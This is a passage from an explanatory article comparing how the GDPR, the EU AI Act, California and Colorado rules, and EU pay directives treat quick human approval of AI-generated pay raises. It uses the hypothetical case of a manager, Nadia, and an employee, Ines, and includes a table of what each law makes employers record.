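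Under the GDPR, Nadia's authority to change the figures doesn't make her approval a real decision if she never really used it. Ines could argue that the raise was an automated decision, and the time stamps would support her case. But a quick approval isn't proof, because Nadia may have thought about her team for weeks and found that the figures matched her own. Her employer could show this if it had recorded her estimates beforehand. Ines would also have to show that the low raise affected her significantly, which is easier with a gap of two percentage points than with a tenth of a point.

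If the tool is more than a fixed formula, the AI Act would classify it as high-risk no matter how carefully Nadia worked. But in December 2026, Article 14 does not yet require the tool's supplier to help her guard against automation bias.

In California, Nadia's approval would probably not count as human involvement, because she looked at nothing except the output. From January the employer would owe Ines a notice and, if she asked, an explanation. If Nadia had spent five minutes on each person's file, the review would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the privacy regulations would not have applied to the tool. Ines would then have had no right under those regulations to learn how it worked, even if Nadia had still missed the second team.

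In Colorado, approving the 40 raises in ten minutes would not in itself break any rule. The employer must give notice that it uses the tool. If the 2% raise counts as an adverse outcome, the employer must also describe the tool's role within 30 days, and Ines could then have the number of teams corrected and ask for a review. Whether the raise counts is arguable, because the law covers pay that is "materially" worse than what similar people get but doesn't define how much worse that is. The draft described in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would also make the employer explain what any human reviewer did, which would be awkward here because Nadia approved the raises so quickly. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so Ines could not sue under it.

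Equal pay law is the simplest to apply. The employer has to justify the pay difference between Ines and her colleague, and it can't cite their responsibilities because both run two teams. How long Nadia spent on the approval doesn't matter. But Ines first has to find out what her colleague earns.

### What employers have to measure

The laws that define human review mostly describe the reviewer's position and knowledge. What they make employers record is much less specific.

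| Law | What makes a human review count | What the employer must measure or keep |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the result, and authority to change it | Evidence that it complies, in whatever form |
| AI Act (from December 2027) | Competence, training, authority and the means to stay aware of automation bias | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months |
| California privacy regulations (from January 2027) | Understanding the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | A risk assessment, if nobody reviews the figures properly |
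| Colorado's law (from January 2027) | Training, authority, use of primary evidence and no defaulting to the output | Records that show compliance, for three years |
| Pay Transparency Directive | Not relevant | Pay gaps between women and men, by category of worker |

None of these laws requires an employer to calculate how often managers override the figures, compare overrides for women and men, or plant errors to see whether managers notice them. The directive comes closest to measuring the harm, but a pay gap can't show whether the tool or the managers caused it. Under Colorado's August draft, developers of covered tools should explain how to monitor them, including with aggregate data where appropriate, but this monitoring concerns the tool more than the people using it.

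The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platform companies such as Uber to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by automated systems affect workers, including their equal treatment. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Because the duty covers decisions that automated systems only supported, it includes decisions that a person approved. Ordinary employers have no such duty for annual raises.

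The laws on human review rest on the assumption that a trained manager with authority will notice a bad figure and change it, but they don't require employers to test that assumption. The European Commission's own experiment gives reason to doubt it, since professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, even after a warning.
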